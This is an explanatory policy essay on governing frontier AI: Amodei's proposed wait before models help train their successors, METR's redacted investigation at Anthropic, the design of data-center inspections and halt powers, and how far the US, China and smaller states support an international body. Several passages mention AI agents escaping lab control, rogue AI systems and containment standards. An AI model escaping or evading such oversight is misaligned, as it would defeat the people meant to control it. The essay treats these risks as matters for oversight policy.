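Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed slowing the use of AI models to build their successors. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) opposes a pause in AI development but calls for American legislation that includes a speed limit. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted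 a 14-day wait for itself that exempts safety research.

Amodei's sixty-day wait is long enough for fifteen consecutive 96-hour council decisions. An international body with a similar rule could therefore use the slow votes of the first position, because the model would be kept out of AI research in the meantime. However, Amodei's wait ends automatically unless the agency extends it, so the restriction would lapse if the council deadlocked.

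Critics consider the waits too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models might follow once AI can build its own successors. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days, though six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

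The wait also doesn't prevent a secret run or stop someone from stealing a copy of the model on its first day. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is observing the wait without seeing how its researchers use the model, and companies guard that information closely.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work in 2026 is the best public evidence of what investigators can learn inside a frontier laboratory. From August 12 to October 29, its staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed employees and saw training data that included measures of computing power, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range of their estimate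 as 1.3 to 3 times.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic published in August, and found that the public version understated the acceleration in the company's AI development. An inspector with access only to published documents would have missed this.

Readers of METR's own report had a similar problem, because METR could publish its overall conclusions freely but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal, according to a German reprint of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. It did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an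 Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were redacted because they were commercially valuable and could show other developers how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

How much a laboratory withholds seems to depend on the question. In a pilot earlier that year at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR studied whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Questions about what makes training faster are much closer to a laboratory's trade secrets.

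In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this falls short of the employee-like access the company promised.

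METR needed 11 weeks with a cooperative company to answer a question that called for judgment. No voting rule can make up for an investigation that long, so a body that has to decide whether research is accelerating dangerously needs its staff in place long before any emergency. Checking whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP is much easier, because inspectors can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the hours they ran, without knowing the model's architecture.

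The other lesson is that a company should not decide what the council reads. If governments receive only a redacted report, they cannot check the staff's conclusions, and they lose the main advantage that verifiable evidence gives them over an agent with its own aims. The treaty could let each council member send two technical experts with security clearance to read the full file at the secretariat, though this would mean trusting 30 more people with a laboratory's secrets. The company would still have a say in what the public reads.

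METR's access also depends on consent. Anthropic invited it in, and CNA notes that AI companies choose their own evaluators, but the laboratory in the invented case would not have invited one.

### Trade secrets and classified sites

Arms control inspectors usually work under managed access, which lets a host protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computer systems. A chemical inspector can still take a sample from a pipe when the computers are logged off. In a data center, the computers are the evidence, so an AI treaty that copied this rule would let the host hide what inspectors had come to see.

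A better rule would limit what information inspectors take away. The UN board describes confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets two parties run a program on private data and learn only the result. Both parties can examine the program first. Such a program might read a cluster's logs and report only the total number of operations. But the board doubts that the method is secure against every state, and the host government in the invented case is the suspected violator. Inspectors would still have to check that the logs were genuine.

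The host might then declare that the data center belongs to its armed forces. If the treaty exempts military sites, as the proposal by Trager and colleagues does, the investigation would end there. If it covers them, inspectors could begin with measurements from outside the building, such as its electricity use. The 10,000 H100s draw about 7 megawatts at their rated 700 watts each, so running them at full speed for 28 hours takes about 197 megawatt-hours. A site that used much less electricity than that could not have reached the limit with those chips, though more efficient chips would need less.

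Such a meter can show that a site uses too little power for a large AI job, but high power use doesn't prove that a site is running one, because a climate model might use just as much. Governments that want to keep inspectors away from their most secret machines could agree to run large AI jobs elsewhere. The UN board suggests neutral data centers that rival states build and guard together. Moving work there would be expensive, and a military would have to reveal at least that the work existed.

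### Powers the staff need before the council meets

If governments keep the final vote but give the oversight body's staff no power to act first, they may vote too late to affect the outcome. In the hypothetical case, a council with 96 hours to deliberate would vote about a day after the run had reached the limit. To stop that run, governments would have to delegate three powers when they wrote the treaty.

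Staff would need the power to enter a suspect site within 24 hours without a vote, and to halt the run temporarily. They would also need the power to order the operator to preserve its logs and every copy of the model, and to disconnect the cluster from outside networks, so that the model was still there when the council met. Governments could still decide whether the host had broken the treaty, whether the run could resume and what penalty should follow.

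A ten-day halt would allow 24 hours for entry, five days for the investigation and 96 hours for the council. Developers regularly save the state of a training run, so they could resume it after the halt with little lost work. A mistaken halt is therefore much easier to undo than a mistaken release. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the cluster would have cost around $310 million. If the chips last four years, ten idle days would waste about $2 million of their value, which the body could repay if the suspicion proved wrong.

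The lost time may hurt a laboratory more than the idle chips. Amodei called Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A ten-day halt would be about a quarter as long as that delay. If staff could repeat the order at will, they could hold back any company that they or a powerful member state disliked, so a second halt at the same site should require a vote unless inspectors have new evidence.

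The council could lift the halt by majority vote at any time. If it had not voted by the eleventh day, the halt could lapse for a host that had given inspectors full access, so that deadlock alone would not keep its data center closed. A host that kept inspectors out would still need a majority vote to reopen.

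## Would the United States and China accept such a body?

An inspectorate that could enter data centers and halt training runs would do most of its work in the United States and China, where most frontier laboratories are. By early December 2026, neither government had agreed to anything close to such an inspectorate, though 32 other governments had asked UN members to consider some kind of international institution.

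### The call from Norway and Finland

On September 21, 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model's capabilities cross a threshold.

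Twenty countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The total rose to 21 countries a day later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*) and 32 by late November (HeadTopics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed at publication. Britain was not necessarily opposed, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

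Anews reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the nuclear agency, but the signatories did not ask for it to have that agency's right to inspect sites. It would bring governments together to decide what to do, which makes it a mild version of the first position. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, the call sets no thresholds and creates no agency or binding tests, so governments would still have to negotiate these. Leaving them out probably made the call easier to sign.

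Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, objected that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce their existing laws, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

### The scientists' letter and the Bridgetown summit

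In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a body with a narrower job. It would set containment standards for models capable of serious cyberattacks and keep a registry of security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Developers would at first have to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks.

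Governments might accept this more readily than a limit on training, because no developer gains when a model escapes. Inspectors could also check a network connection more easily than a model's capabilities. But even the EU may not see the need. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said a few days before the letter that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, although the Commission's president had signed the Norwegian and Finnish call.

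France took a separate route. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on November 9 governments and AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Within two weeks, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed this Paris Call for AI Security, according to dpa-AFX. President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access, the kind of sanction the fourth position relies on.

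On November 23 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. WAM (2026) reports that he did not want a single model for every country. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would be a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation.

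The summit did not cover military AI, and the organizers planned no negotiated outcome. They expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts to attend, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either government had committed to the framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor, whom governments had not yet chosen when he set the deadline, will be responsible for it.

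### What Washington and Beijing have said

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. A year later Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, with no formal enforcement mechanism. That month President Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

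China supports international governance of AI. On July 16, 2026, China and 28 other countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The organization's stated aim is to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The article does not mention inspections or penalties.

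At a conference the next day, President Xi Jinping called for more awareness of AI's risks and for keeping the technology under human control. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he also opposed stretching the idea of national security and putting one country's security above that of others. He was probably referring to American limits on exports of advanced chips. If so, China might ask the United States to ease those limits in exchange for admitting inspectors.

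Beijing is also suspicious of proposals to slow down. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, the Chinese Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering, according to *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, a column in The Brussels Times. Amodei's essay gave Beijing some grounds for suspicion, because it combined the slowdown with tighter export controls meant to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". The column argues that a binding slowdown would freeze the race while the United States was still ahead.

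The two governments have agreed to talk. At a summit in Washington in late September they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by the end of November. Their statements are nearly identical except for the name of the technology, as the texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", while Beijing kept "AI". China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

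Before the summit, officials had suggested using a hotline to warn each other of rogue AI systems anywhere in the world. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, either side could also use it to explain that an autonomous system had done something that might look like an attack. Each government would still decide what to tell the other, and nobody would verify what it said. The talks may still help a future inspectorate, because the two governments will have to work out what counts as an incident.

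### How great powers have accepted inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five recognized nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but all five have voluntarily offered some civilian facilities for inspection. President Lyndon Johnson made the first offer in 1967, largely to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. His offer excluded activities of direct national security significance. The U.S. government lists the eligible facilities and can remove them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects only a few of them. China has had a similar agreement since 1989.

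The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exemption and does not allow reservations to its articles. But in 1998 the US Congress passed an implementing law that lets the president refuse any inspection in the United States that may threaten national security. The law also stops inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Refusing a surprise ("challenge") inspection would breach the convention, but no president has yet had to decide whether to refuse one. The United States did let inspectors verify the destruction of its entire declared stockpile, which it no longer wanted and finished destroying in 2023.

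Washington and Moscow accepted much more when the inspections were reciprocal. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each kept inspectors outside a missile factory in the other country for 13 years. This is the nearest precedent for keeping foreign inspectors at a data center, although they mostly checked what left the factory and did not examine how it worked. If one side had obstructed the inspectors, the other could have done the same. But such arrangements depend on relations between the two governments. Inspections under their later New START treaty stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. China has no comparable treaty with the United States.

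An exemption like the one for nuclear weapons states would do far more damage in AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency could leave five countries' weapons programs alone because its task was to stop other countries from starting their own. An AI body that exempted the United States and China would inspect only countries where few companies train frontier models.

The United States has been leaving international organizations. Its withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect in January 2026, and that month Trump ordered the government to leave 66 other bodies, 31 of them part of the UN system. But it remained in the International Atomic Energy Agency and sponsored that year's resolutions on Iran. The administration may therefore be willing to support a body that investigates its rivals. It is much less certain that it would let the same body investigate an American company.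 A later president could reverse either decision.

### Two states, fifteen or all members

Governments deciding whether to join will also ask who has the final vote. The MIRI draft would at first give it to the United States and China. The If Anyone Builds It treaty would give it to a council of 15 with five permanent seats. A third option is to let every member vote on each case. The table assumes that all 193 UN members join and that every member entitled to vote does so.

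| Who decides | Votes needed for an ordinary decision | What the US or China can do alone | What a small state gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 2 of 2 | Block any decision | No vote |
| Council of 15 | 8 of 15 | Cast one vote | A seat for two years in about 38, if the other 188 countries take equal turns |
| All members | 97 of 193 | Cast one vote | The same vote as the US or China |

The great powers have a reasonable case for a small council. They would have to open their laboratories and do much of the enforcing, and two delegations can meet faster and keep secrets better than 193. One vote per country also gives small populations disproportionate weight, since the 129 least populous UN members, with about 8 percent of the world's people, could form a two-thirds majority.

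The United States and China could not run the system alone. A limit on chips needs cooperation from the other countries in the supply chain. A dangerous model could also harm countries that had no part in approving it. At the launch of China's organization, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

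Barbados has made the smaller states' case most directly. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the General Assembly in September that small island developing states make up about a quarter of the world's nations but have no permanent representation on the Security Council. Walker reports in *Barbados* that she also supported a French and Mexican initiative to restrain use of the veto in cases of mass atrocity. In Bridgetown she said that small states often cannot influence rules that affect them, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*.

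Mottley said yes when asked whether a laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wants governments to be able to shut off any AI model they buy, as a condition of the purchase. Poorer countries have few defenses of their own. Gill noted that low-income countries have six incident response teams among them, compared with 500 in high-income countries.

Some of these demands can be met without a vote on every training run. Barbados could write an off-switch into its own contracts, though that would not stop an agent run from abroad. For the hacked bank, it would need a right to compensation and a way to have the incident investigated. Even if a small council handled emergencies, an AI treaty could let any member request an inspection, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and require the body to publish its answer. The veto over inspections in the MIRI draft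 would undermine this right.

### What a veto would buy

The usual argument for a veto is that great powers will not join without one, and the Soviet Union did object to losing its veto over sanctions under the Baruch Plan. But the United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives no government a veto. That precedent may not apply to AI, because the three countries gave up weapons their armed forces could do without, whereas the United States and China both consider AI central to their future power.

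A veto is worth conceding only if the body can still stop some violations in the countries that hold it. Suppose developers commit 100 serious violations, 90 of them in the United States and China. If the two countries stay out, the body stops 9 of the 10 violations elsewhere. If a veto persuades them to join, they might let the body stop 9 of their own 90 but shield their allies, so that it stops only 5 of the other 10. The total would then be 14, five more than without them. If they never allowed action against their own laboratories, the total would be 5, four fewer than if they had stayed out. Other governments might also relax their precautions because they believed the body was watching everyone.

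A veto would weaken the body less if it covered only penalties. Inspectors could still establish the facts, and other governments could respond on their own, as they can after a finding by the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors. A veto that also covered inspections could leave those governments without established facts to respond to.

Negotiators could offer a rule closer to the American chemical weapons law. A head of government could refuse an inspection on security grounds, but would have to do so publicly and within a few hours. The staff would report the refusal to all members, who could then restrict trade in chips or AI services. A government with a good reason to protect a military site could do so, but would risk these restrictions each time. The United States might find this easier to accept than a binding duty to admit inspectors, because it already claims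 a similar right. The rule would still be a weak safeguard against a government that had decided to hide a dangerous project and could withstand the restrictions.

### Starting without either power

Some leaders are already preparing to act without Washington. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that when Støre messaged the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, about his plan, Carney agreed within ten minutes. Carney has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, an opinion piece published by Mint in February, argues for such a coalition because each superpower can use the other's progress as an excuse for not slowing down.

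A coalition could keep an incident registry, train inspectors and agree on common tests. It could also deal with companies directly, as France did in Paris, and make access to its markets depend on their cooperation. That would give it some influence over models that companies want to sell abroad, but almost none over a model that a laboratory used only for its own research or supplied only to its country's armed forces.

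An agreement that the strongest military powers don't join can lose members who feel threatened by them. More than 160 countries joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Finland left in January 2026 because it feared Russia, which was still free to use the weapons, and Estonia and Latvia had left shortly before. Finland, Estonia and Latvia have all signed the Norwegian and Finnish call. An AI coalition might keep its members more easily at first, since few of them have frontier laboratories and they would be giving up little. The pressure to leave would grow if members wanted to build their own frontier models.

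Its founders would also have to avoid making the body look like a Western club. China has its own organization in Shanghai, and the United States is unlikely to accept inspectors from there. But governments don't have to choose a side. Kazakhstan, for example, is a founding member of the Chinese organization and also signed the call. If the coalition set up its body under the UN and left its voting rules open to renegotiation, either power could join later without simply accepting terms others had written. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed to inspect each other's data centers, the coalition could supply trained inspectors from third countries.
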